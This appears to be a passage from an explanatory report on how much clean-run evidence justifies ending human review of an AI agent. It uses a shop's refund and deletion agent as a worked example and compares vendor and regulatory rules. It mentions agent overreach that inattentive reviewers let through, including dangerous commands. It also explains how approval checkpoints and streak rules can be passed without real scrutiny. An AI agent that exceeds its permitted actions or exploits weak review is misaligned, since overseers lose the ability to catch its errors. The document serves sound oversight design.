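The resulting limit applies only to the mix of requests the shop tested. If the test didn't include a customer who writes "close this" about a complaint, it doesn't cover the mistake of closing that customer's account instead. Running 60 old requests 50 times each also provides much less evidence than running 3,000 different ones.

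Alternatively, the shop could keep requiring a person to approve every deletion, which takes about ten minutes a day. Taneja and Weber's system always requires review for 13 of its 33 classes of action, including destructive commands and access to credentials, however clean the record, because they reason that a clean record doesn't make an unrecoverable action any easier to undo.

### When reviewers miss failures

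The bound assumes that someone notices every failure. If reviewers detect only a share $s$ of them, a run looks like a failure with probability $sp$ instead of $p$, and the upper limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

If the shop had the coding testers' detection rate of 13.6%, it would need about 22,000 apparently clean cases instead of 2,995, which would take 110 days instead of 15. This is only an illustration. At a detection rate of 60%, it would need about 5,000 cases.

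The detection rate is also an estimate. If reviewers stopped 12 of 20 seeded errors, the true rate could be as low as 39%, which would raise the requirement to about 7,700 cases. Because both numbers could be wrong, the combined confidence is about 92.5% instead of 95%. Seeding more errors may reduce the requirement faster than collecting more clean runs.

It also matters how the shop counts the refunds that reviewers refuse. When a reviewer stops a bad refund, no customer is harmed, but the agent has still failed. If the shop counts only the errors that reach customers, it measures the agent and the reviewer together, even though the agent will work without the reviewer once promoted. Taneja and Weber acknowledge this problem in their own system and know of no way to solve it from approval records alone. Seeded errors and a second check of approved cases partly address it.

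### When cases resemble one another

Customer-service cases often aren't independent. If a batch of blenders has weak jugs, 20 customers may send similar photos in a week, and an agent that judges one correctly will probably judge the others correctly too. Survey statisticians use a standard correction for this. If the cases come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ cases contain roughly as much information as

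$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. When $\rho$ is 0, the cases are unrelated and nothing changes. When it is 1, each group counts as a single case.

Suppose the shop has 3,000 clean cases in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.1. The denominator is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, so the record provides as much evidence as about 1,034 independent cases. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 0.29% instead of 0.1%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 8,700 clean cases in total, or 43 days.

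A record without failures can't be used to estimate $\rho$, because the correlation describes how failures cluster. The shop would have to estimate it from earlier failures or from tests on a trial target, and should try several values. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models the dependence with a separate probability that a run fails when the one before it failed. In this model, the assessor states how confident they are that runs depend on each other instead of assuming independence.

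Grouping also can't make up for a type of case missing from the sample, such as the new file format that caused the Toronto kidney model to fail.

### How likely the next cases are to be clean

A manager who is about to remove the reviewer may care less about the limit on $p$ than about whether the next month will go well. Answering that takes Bayesian statistics, which start from a prior, a description of how plausible each failure rate was before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the chance that the next $m$ cases are all clean after $n$ clean ones is

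$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 clean cases, the chance that the next 200 are all clean is about 94%. The chance that the next 3,000 are all clean is about 50%, as it is whenever the number of future cases equals the number of clean cases so far. To be 95% confident of 3,000 more clean cases, or 15 days' worth, the shop would need about 57,000 clean cases first, which would take more than nine months.

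*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same result for software that runs continuously. If the software has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, and there is no earlier evidence, it has a 50:50 chance of running for at least another 1,000 hours before failing.

The answer depends on the prior. If the shop's earlier evidence counted as another 3,000 clean runs, the chance of a clean second 3,000 would rise from one half to two thirds. A sceptic who thought high failure rates more plausible than low ones, with a prior proportional to $p$, would put the chance at one quarter. All three estimates use the same 3,000 cases, so an argument for promotion should state its prior.

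### Stopping early

Teams don't like to wait for a fixed number of cases when the answer seems obvious after a week. They can instead use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. The test compares an acceptable failure rate with an unacceptable one and stops as soon as the results fit one much better than the other.

Suppose the shop considers refunds ready at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and unacceptable at 1 in 100, and accepts a 5% chance of a wrong decision in either case. A clean run is slightly more likely with a ready agent than with an unacceptable one, by a factor of 0.999/0.99, while a failure is ten times as likely with the unacceptable agent. The shop can turn these ratios into a running score in which each clean refund adds one point and each failure subtracts 254. It promotes refunds at 326 points and sends the agent back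 for repairs at −326.

With no failures, the test ends after 326 refunds, or about seven days. If the hundredth refund is wrong, the score drops from 99 to −155, and the agent then needs 481 more clean refunds to reach the passing score of 326. A second failure within roughly the first 180 refunds would end the test. A comparable fixed-sample test needs 628 refunds and allows up to two failures. A good agent passes the sequential test after about 400 refunds on average.

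The sequential test controls errors only at the two rates it compares. An agent that fails once in 300 refunds has a failure rate between them and might pass, so passing doesn't show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. To compare 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 1,000, the shop would need about 3,270 clean refunds.

Checking an ordinary test every day doesn't give the same protection, because its 95% confidence applies to one planned look at the data. Suppose the shop recalculates the 95% limit each evening and promotes the agent the first time it falls below 1%. An agent that really fails in 1% of refunds has a 5% chance of passing on the sixth day, when 300 refunds with no failures would be enough. It can still pass later if it has had only one failure by the tenth day, two by the thirteenth or three by the sixteenth. By then the chance that it has passed on one of those days is nearly 10%, and that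 chance keeps rising as the shop keeps checking.

This problem is worse under a rule that requires an unbroken run of successes. Taneja and Weber require 59 consecutive clean approvals for a 5% limit, and any refusal resets the count to zero. They calculate that an agent that fails 5% of the time would take 392 approvals on average to pass. They present this as a drawback of the rule, but it also means that such an agent eventually passes. Even an agent that fails 10% of the time would pass after about 5,000 refunds on average, or 100 days at the shop. The shop should count all failures since the current version started, not only those since the last reset.

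Testing many things at once creates the same risk. If the shop tests 20 types of action and each has a failure rate exactly at its limit, it should expect to promote about one of them wrongly. A team that tries many thresholds for automation and keeps the best one is also likely to pick one that did well partly by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) tests all the candidate rules together to keep the chance of choosing one that breaks the error limit below a set level.

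*READY or Not* (2026) uses a simpler safeguard. It picks the threshold on one set of cases, freezes it, and tests it on 375 others. The resulting 95% limit covers only the cases the system handles alone. For cases the system passes to people, the paper assumes a success rate for human review instead of measuring one.

### Why testing alone can't prove very low failure rates

For some serious harms, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is far too high. If the agent could send one customer's full records to another, the shop might want a rate below one in a million. Showing that would take about three million clean cases, or 41 years.

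Engineers who build aircraft controls have faced an extreme form of this problem for decades. Butler and Finelli consider a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so testing one copy would take over a million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this, because testing finds the frequent faults first and leaves the rare ones. In their data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to rule that out by testing is to run the system for another long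 period without failure.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this argument to self-driving cars. American drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, so the zero-failure bound requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance (Strigini, 2021). Some of the comparisons in Kalra and Paddock's study require hundreds of billions of miles. *CUBICS* (2026) still calls mileage alone an impractical way to show that catastrophic events are rare.

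This argument applies to the shop's rarest and worst failures, for which a month without incident is almost no evidence of safety. For ordinary refunds, it takes weeks rather than centuries to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

### What earlier evidence can add

Researchers who accept these limits reply that engineers know more about a system than its mileage before they put it on the road. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) combines test results with that earlier knowledge, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics require a complete prior, which few people can justify in detail. With this method, the assessor makes only a limited claim, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this goal", and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with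 that claim.

If $\theta$ is the confidence that the rate is at or below a goal $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ clean runs the confidence that it is at or below a less strict limit $p$ is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For the driving example, Zhao and colleagues assume the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets that goal, 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, are enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. With only 10% prior confidence, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

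The shop could set a goal of one failure in 10,000 cases and calculate how many clean cases would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The formula gives about 830 cases if the shop starts out 90% confident that the agent meets the goal, 3,270 if it starts at 50% and 5,710 if it starts at 10%. Compared with the plain zero-failure bound, starting at 90% shortens testing by about 11 days, and starting at 10% lengthens it by almost two weeks.

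The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini insist that a strong prior needs a scientific basis, and doubt that a good development process provides one. Someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the median time to first failure is a million hours essentially has to believe it before testing starts. A fluent demonstration by a new model doesn't justify 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000. Thousands of judged cases on a trial target might, but the shop can't also count those cases in $n$.

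Limits on damage give more confidence, because part of the safety claim then rests on a simple program instead of the model. Zhao and colleagues mention safety systems that only need to bring a car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The shop's equivalent is a payment program that blocks any automatic refund above $50. It then matters much less whether the agent would ever propose a $400 refund, and the developers can test the limit directly by trying to break it.

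### Gradual exposure

A company can also start small, so that early failures affect few people while the evidence accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how far ahead a clean record justifies confidence. They start with a prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause the harm. The table applies their results to a shop that has had 1,000 clean cases and wants 95% confidence that the next stretch will also be clean.

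| Prior confidence that no such fault exists | Further cases covered |
|---|---|
| 7% | 40 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 82% | 1,000 |
| 92% | 5,000 |

With a prior of 50%, the shop could let the agent handle 200 more cases. If those went well, the shop would have 1,200 clean cases, enough to justify another 240. Most of the confidence about a long run of future cases would still come from the prior.

The conservative assumption makes a large difference. Suppose the shop is 50% confident that the agent has no such fault, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates from 0 to 1. Most of those rates are so high that 3,000 clean cases rule them out, so the shop becomes 99.98% confident that the next 3,000 will be clean. Bishop and colleagues' method instead assumes the least favourable failure rate for the other 50%, which lowers that confidence to 83%. Two people who both start at 50% could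 therefore reach very different conclusions because of an assumption neither had thought about.

Under their method, the same evidence covers less time as volume grows. If a pilot handles 20 cases a day for 50 days, and its 1,000 clean cases justify confidence in the next 1,000, that confidence covers another 50 days at the same pace but only five at 200 cases a day. The shop should therefore raise the volume in steps and check the results before each increase.

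A prior chance that a language model's judgement has no faults is hard to defend, because agents vary so much from run to run. Such a prior is easier to defend for harms that the harness blocks. Even then, gradual exposure limits how many people are harmed, but the first customers still bear a risk that nobody has measured. Gradual exposure also fails if nobody notices the harm, because the shop would then expand the rollout based on a record that only looks clean.

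### What a new model or prompt does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the agent that will act is the same one that produced the clean record. If the shop switches to a new model, it has to decide how much of the old record to count. Zhao and colleagues give a conservative answer that depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old.

Suppose the shop collected the 830 clean cases that its 90% prior required, then changed the agent. If the shop is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no more cases. If it is 99% confident, the formula requires about 240 more clean cases, and if it is 80% confident, about 2,190. The last figure is higher than the original 830 because the shop strongly believed that the first version met the goal, but has only the weaker belief that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

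Correcting a spelling mistake in the email signature might justify 99%. A new model usually doesn't, even if it scores higher on public benchmarks, because it may make different mistakes that existing evaluations miss, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model. If the shop rents its model from a vendor, it should use a fixed version, since an automatic update could change the agent without anyone restarting the count.

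To test a change with less human review, the shop could run both versions on 1,000 saved cases and have people judge only those where the decisions differ. If the old version's decisions were correct, any error the new version makes must be among those cases. The old version will sometimes decide the same case differently on a second run, so the shop should run it twice to see how often that happens.

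Different changes affect different parts of the record:

- **A new model or prompt** can alter every decision, so the clean runs no longer count directly. Tests of the harness remain valid if nobody has changed it.
- **A new tool** creates actions that the old record doesn't contain. If the agent can now issue gift cards, it has no clean runs with gift cards, and it may use them where it used to pay refunds.
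- **A new kind of customer** leaves the evidence for existing customers intact but adds a group without any. If the shop starts selling abroad and receives 20 foreign cases a day, 2,995 clean ones take 150 days.

*CUBICS* keeps a separate failure rate for each situation so that a change in the mix doesn't invalidate the whole record. For shifts the shop can anticipate, Rabanser and colleagues divide an agent's accuracy when tools fail by its ordinary accuracy. If the agent resolves 90% of test cases correctly under normal conditions but only 72% when the order system times out, the ratio is 0.8. The shop would then know its clean record depends on a reliable order system.

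A change in the evaluation can also raise the number of failures, even when the agent is the same. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that deployment decisions can vary with the sample of tasks, their difficulty, the software environment and the judge.

### Expected loss

A failure rate becomes a reason to promote or hold back an agent only when combined with how often the agent acts and what a failure costs:

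$$\text{expected loss} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{volume} \times \text{cost per failure}$$

At 50 refunds a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 18 bad refunds a year. If each costs $360, the shop loses about $6,600 a year. A $50 cap on automatic refunds reduces this to at most about $900 without any more clean runs.

An average cost can mislead when some failures cost far more than others. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes most agent failures as benign and some as catastrophic, so the shop should calculate the loss from each kind separately and add up the results. Rabanser and colleagues weight violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 depending on severity. These weights are useful for comparing models, but they make the worst violation only four times as bad as the mildest, while a $360 overpayment costs the shop 72 times as much as a $5 one.

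Separate calculations for each type of failure require logs that record the type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs which only count failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. For example, a log entry with only the words "refund wrong" could refer to a customer who received $5 too much or one who never got the money they were owed.

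Making an action reversible lowers the cost of each failure, which can reduce the possible loss more than years of testing would. After two months with one clean deletion a day, the upper limit on the deletion failure rate is 4.9%, or about 18 wrong deletions a year. If each permanent deletion costs the shop $2,000 in lost business and legal work, it could lose up to $36,000 a year. If the shop instead keeps deleted accounts for 30 days and can restore one for $20 of staff time, the possible loss falls to about $360 a year. To get the same reduction from testing alone, the shop would need about 17 years of clean daily deletions.

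This assumes that someone always notices in time. If $r$ is the share of mistakes that people notice and repair within the 30 days, the average cost is

$$r \times \$20 + (1-r) \times \$2{,}000$$

When people notice 80% of the mistakes, a wrong deletion costs $416 on average and the yearly loss could reach $7,400. An email telling the customer about the deletion and how to undo it would therefore save more than a cheaper way of restoring accounts.

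The shop can compare these losses with the cost of its reviewer, which is about $1,800 a year for ten minutes a day at $30 an hour. A reviewer who stops 60% of wrong deletions would prevent at most $21,000 in losses if deletions were permanent, $4,400 if customers noticed 80% of the mistakes in time, and about $200 if every mistake were caught and reversed. The savings could be much smaller, because the true failure rate may be well below 4.9%, but the shop has no evidence yet that it is.

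## Waiting periods and thresholds in vendor guidance and regulation

Companies that sell agents also advise customers on when to stop reviewing them, but they don't base this advice on calculations like those above. Microsoft recommends a waiting period, GitLab asks each team to choose its own success rate, and GitHub lets reviewers decide based on their impression of the output.

### Microsoft's two to four weeks

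Microsoft tells customers of its Azure SRE Agent to start in Review mode and observe the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks. It doesn't explain why it chose this period. When customers find patterns they always approve, Microsoft advises them to switch those triggers to Autonomous mode. A trigger is an event that starts the agent, such as an alert about high memory use.

The advice to promote one trigger at a time is sensible. Microsoft also recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for incidents in test systems, daily health checks and cost reports. New agents start in Review, but incident response plans default to Autonomous, so a customer who accepts that default for a production incident skips the waiting period.

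Going back a stage can also require more than one change. If a team switches the agent's general mode back to Review after an accident, any plan already set to Autonomous will keep acting without approval until someone changes that plan too.

How much evidence two to four weeks provides depends on the number of cases the agent handles. The table uses the zero-failure bound from the previous section to give the highest plausible failure rate, at 95% confidence, when no failures have been observed.

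| Cases | After two clean weeks | After four clean weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 a day (everything the shop's agent handles) | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 50 a day (refunds) | 0.43% | 0.21% |
| 5 a day | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 1 a day (account deletions) | 19% | 10% |
| 2 a week | 53% | 31% |

The last row may be the most realistic for a team that maintains servers, since a given kind of incident may occur only a few times a month. Even if the team approved every proposal for such an incident over four weeks, it still couldn't rule out that the agent is wrong 30% of the time.

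These limits also depend on reviewers noticing every failure. If the shop's reviewers catch only 60% of bad refunds, the four-week limit for refunds rises from 0.21% to 0.36%.

T-Tech also takes about two weeks to bring a new procedure to partial automation, but it has far more traffic than the shop and scores random samples of finished chats. The similar timing therefore doesn't mean two weeks would be enough elsewhere.

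### Thresholds without a number

GitLab asks teams to write down the acceptance or success rate that would justify less oversight of a step, and the number of cases over which they will measure it. It gives no universal figure for either, which is reasonable because a tolerable failure rate for sorting emails would be far too high for deleting accounts. The number of cases matters because the same success rate is weaker evidence when it comes from a smaller sample. An agent could meet a 98% target with 49 successes out of 50 or 490 out of 500. With 95% confidence, its true failure rate could be as high as 9.1% in the first case and 3.4% in the second.

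GitLab also suggests checking whether the people who rely on the agent are comfortable with its current stage. Their comfort is weak evidence, since participants in Yan's experiment felt in control no matter how much overreach they let through. Discomfort deserves more attention, because employees who distrust the agent may have seen errors that nobody recorded.

GitLab warns in the same guide that a checkpoint nobody really uses is worse than none, because it creates confidence without scrutiny. That goes a little far, since even the inattentive coding testers stopped one dangerous command in seven. Such a checkpoint does more harm than good only if the team drops other precautions because of it. The warning is still a good reason not to use the acceptance rate as the threshold, although GitLab allows it. The shop would do better to define success by a second check of approved refunds and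 require a minimum detection rate on seeded errors.

GitHub describes a common way to adopt staged mode, its version of a dry run. A team runs the workflow on a real event, reviews the preview, adjusts the prompt or settings, and repeats this until the output looks correct. The team then turns staged mode off. GitHub doesn't say how many previews should look correct before the team does so.

This is a good way to find obvious faults, such as a wrong label or a badly formatted comment, but a poor test of reliability, because it can end with the first success. An agent that gets half its cases wrong has an 87.5% chance of producing at least one correct preview in three attempts, even if the adjustments made no difference. The final preview may also be the only one from the final prompt. After the last adjustment, the shop should leave the agent's instructions unchanged and start counting clean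 runs from zero.

Many of the workflows GitHub has in mind post comments or open issues, which a person can close in seconds. An informal standard may be good enough for them, but using it for refunds would be a mistake.

### When the calendar matters

For some failures, the strength of the evidence depends on how many cases the agent handles, regardless of how many weeks that takes. If the agent occasionally misreads a photo of a cracked jug, the shop can learn as much from 3,000 varied photos in two weeks as in a year.

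Other failures depend on the date. At the end of the month, the shop's accountants may lock the books, and the payment system then rejects refunds on older orders. In late November, discounts make the price a customer paid differ from the price on the website. In January, people return presents that someone else bought, and the agent has to decide whose card to refund. An agent could handle 5,600 cases in four weeks of September without seeing the sales or the returned presents, and handling more cases that month wouldn't test it on either.

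Complaints also take time to arrive. Suppose banks need three weeks to report a fraudulent refund. In a four-week trial with 1,400 refunds, only the 350 from the first week have had the full three weeks. A clean record then puts an upper limit of about 0.85% on the rate of this kind of failure, not the 0.21% it would be if all 1,400 counted. In a two-week trial, none of the refunds have had enough time.

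The shop can partly avoid the wait by giving the agent old cases for which any complaints have already arrived. The harness would have to hide everything that entered the records after the original decision; otherwise the agent could read that the customer turned out to be a fraudster. Replaying last December's cases would also give some idea of how the agent handles the holidays, although this year's products and discounts may differ.

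The shop could wait until it has met both a minimum number of cases and a minimum period. A period of about seven weeks would include at least one month-end and leave three weeks for complaints about that month-end's refunds to arrive. Waiting a year to include every season is hardly practical. Instead, the shop could let the agent issue refunds without approval from October and have a person approve them again for the last week of November.

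### What the EU requires

Regulators have more experience with the gradual release of automated trading and driving systems than of language-model agents. The table shows which of their rules and proposals cover language-model agents.

| Rule or proposal | Does it cover language-model agents? | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, in high-risk uses such as credit scoring | People who can overrule and stop the system |
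| EU AI Act, Article 60 | Yes, for tests of high-risk uses before release | A maximum test period |
| EU regulation on algorithmic trading | Yes, if an investment firm lets one trade | Testing, then limits on size |
| California's rules on driverless cars | No, a comparison only | A minimum number of miles at each stage |
| Singapore's guidelines on AI risk | Yes, at financial institutions | Controls in proportion to the risk |
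| Singapore's SAFR framework | Yes, but only as a proposal for finance | A check before every action |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the problem that the experiments measured. The Act sets no detection rate that reviewers must reach and no period they must wait before acting on what they see.

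The shop's refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system, because the Act's list focuses on areas such as employment, credit and access to essential services. A lender that used a similar agent to decide who gets a loan would have to comply with the high-risk rules once they take effect.

Article 60 lets companies test some high-risk systems under real-world conditions before releasing them. A test may last only as long as its purpose requires, up to six months, with a possible extension of another six. The limit is presumably meant to stop companies from keeping people in an experiment indefinitely, so reaching it is not evidence that an agent is ready.

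Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, which matters more for dry runs. A refund waiting for approval would meet this condition, but a permanently deleted account would not.

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading date from 2017, before modern language models, but they apply to any investment firm whose software decides on orders with little or no human involvement. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm in an environment separate from production. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the release.

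The firm must also deploy the algorithm in a controlled way, with limits set in advance on the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of markets it uses. The rules set no minimum number of weeks. They mainly limit the damage an undetected fault can do, whereas a waiting period is meant to reveal the fault.

The shop could do the same by letting the agent issue up to 20 refunds a day without approval, each for $50 or less. Those refunds couldn't cost the shop more than $1,000 a day, however badly the agent behaved, and the shop would know this before collecting any clean runs.

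### California's miles

California comes closest to setting a numerical threshold. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a manufacturer of driverless cars must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. The California DMV summarises the requirement in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) as 50,000 miles at each testing phase for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles.

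In the adopted text, California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the test conditions matter as much as the mileage. Before using public roads, the manufacturer must test its cars under controlled conditions that, like a trial target, resemble the intended environment as closely as practicable. The 50,000 miles with a safety driver must cover all the conditions in which the car will drive itself. For trucks, up to 400,000 of the first 500,000 miles can be driven in other states, but the remaining 100,000 must be driven in California under the intended conditions.

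This rule measures exposure in miles, so the calendar time can vary widely. Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish the first 50,000 miles in 25 days, and 100 cars would finish in two and a half days.

The mileage requirement sets no maximum number of failures. The manufacturer reports system failures, collisions and hard braking from the past year, and the department decides whether the car is ready for the next stage. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case that covers 14 areas, including testing, cybersecurity and misuse. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the department has a lot of discretion, because it must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk" and the rules don't define that term.

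A manufacturer needs 100,000 miles in total before deploying an ordinary car. To show with mileage alone that the car causes no more deaths than human drivers do, it would need 275 million miles. The required distance is much more likely to reveal common problems, such as a car that stops in traffic and can't continue. The department has to rely on the safety case for rare disasters.

California also gives partial credit for earlier evidence. Seven kinds of change, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation, require a modified permit. To apply for one during driverless testing, the manufacturer of an ordinary car needs 25,000 miles with a safety driver, half the original requirement. The department doesn't derive this figure from a failure rate, but the manufacturer at least knows in advance which changes require new evidence. The shop could list similar changes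 for its agent, such as a new model, a new tool or a new country.

Vendors' guidance for agents has no equivalent to California's requirements for people who supervise autonomous vehicles. A test driver there needs a good driving record and training that includes practice in recovering from hazardous situations. Manufacturers must also explain how they will reduce fatigue among remote drivers. Microsoft lets only administrators give approvals, which ensures that approvers have authority but not that they can spot a bad proposal. At the shop, seeded errors would give the person approving proposals practice and also test them.

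### Singapore's guidance for financial agents

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. They set out what MAS expects and let institutions choose controls that suit their own use of AI.

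According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), financial institutions need an inventory of their AI systems and a way to assess risks by October 2027, and have another year to put rigorous testing, monitoring and human control in place. The assessment must consider the system's autonomy and the possible consequences of poor performance. Basic policies are enough for drafting and proofreading emails, while credit and insurance decisions need stronger controls. An agent that also sends the emails has more autonomy, so a bank couldn't assume that basic policies were enough for it.

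The institution also remains accountable for AI it buys. A bank that removed its reviewers after the two to four weeks a vendor recommended would still have to justify that decision itself. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance it needs for agents.

In July 2026, MAS and a group of financial companies proposed a more specific framework, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). It places a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and its execution, so that no action goes ahead unless the system has declared, authorised and assessed it. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, so banks are not required to follow it.

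According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR is for agents that act on their own, such as by starting payments or submitting trading orders, rather than those that only make recommendations. Its rationale, as summarised in Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026), is that such agents work faster than people can practically intervene. SAFR's checkpoint is therefore mostly automatic, but it refers some actions to a person.

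SAFR requires a check on every action, however long the agent's clean record, and promotion only changes whether a person or a program makes the decision. Microsoft's Autonomous mode has no such checkpoint unless the customer adds one. If the shop promoted refunds under SAFR, the payment program would keep checking the amount, the order and the customer's other refunds after human review ended.

Singapore's digital development agency, IMDA, also has guidance on agents outside finance. The guidance ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's autonomy, and suggests limiting the agent's access to tools when planning the system. For the shop, this is a more useful starting point than a waiting period in weeks, because it treats refunds and permanent deletions differently from the start.

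### What review costs

Companies have a financial incentive to end review early. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable running costs of an agent performing a customer-service task at a bank. Tokens, the units of text the model processes, account for only 20–25%. McKinsey doesn't show how it calculated these figures. They exclude fixed costs such as infrastructure and maintenance, so oversight is a smaller share of the total.

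McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. If the same share applied to the customer-service agent, reviewing every run instead would take five to ten times as much staff time and raise total variable costs roughly four- to eightfold. That would give a bank good reason to choose carefully which cases its experts review.

Oversight can account for a large share of the total cost without costing much. If tokens became cheaper, oversight's share would rise even if the reviewers cost the same. An agent can also save money while people continue to review some of its work. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, the total cost falls from about $50–150 per customer to $10–30, although two to four teams of people still oversee the work.

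Reviewing all 200 cases at 33 seconds each costs the shop about $55 a day. Extending a trial by two weeks costs $770, about as much as two of the $360 overpayments for coffee machines. The shop can afford a few more weeks of full review to get better evidence, but making it permanent would be expensive, at around $20,000 a year.

Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that banks should find out whether each checkpoint catches serious problems, changes what the agent does or only adds delay. He accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. Counting interventions can't establish whether a checkpoint is worth keeping, for the same reason that an acceptance rate can't.

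### The case for and against fixed periods

A fixed waiting period is simple and hard to manipulate. A manager under pressure to launch can lower a success threshold, count refusals as matters of style, or reach the required number of cases with a week of easy ones, but can't make four weeks pass faster. The period also gives slow complaints time to arrive, and the company knows in advance how much the review will cost.

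The main objection to a fixed waiting period is that it doesn't account for how many cases the agent handles or how bad a failure could be. Four weeks may be plenty for a daily cost report, but if an agent deletes one account a day, they cover only 28 deletions. A period can also end without anyone having learned anything. Microsoft doesn't say what should happen if an administrator refuses a proposal in the third week, so one team might start again while another carries on because 27 of the 28 days went well.

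These are good reasons not to treat the end of the period as a pass. They are much weaker objections to a minimum period combined with a required number of cases and a limit on failures. The combined rule can still delay a good agent unnecessarily, but the shop can calculate the cost of that delay at $55 a day.

McKinsey reports that companies often need to adjust production agents every couple of days as models, systems and business requirements change. At that pace, a four-week trial would cover about 14 versions of the shop's agent. The last version would have handled only 400 cases, so even if it had no failures, the shop could rule out only failure rates above 0.75%, compared with 0.05% for an agent that hadn't changed during the trial. To reach the lower figure, the shop would have to postpone improvements until the trial ended, including some that customers would notice. If it found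 a serious fault in the third week, it should fix the fault and restart the count for every type of action that the fix could affect.
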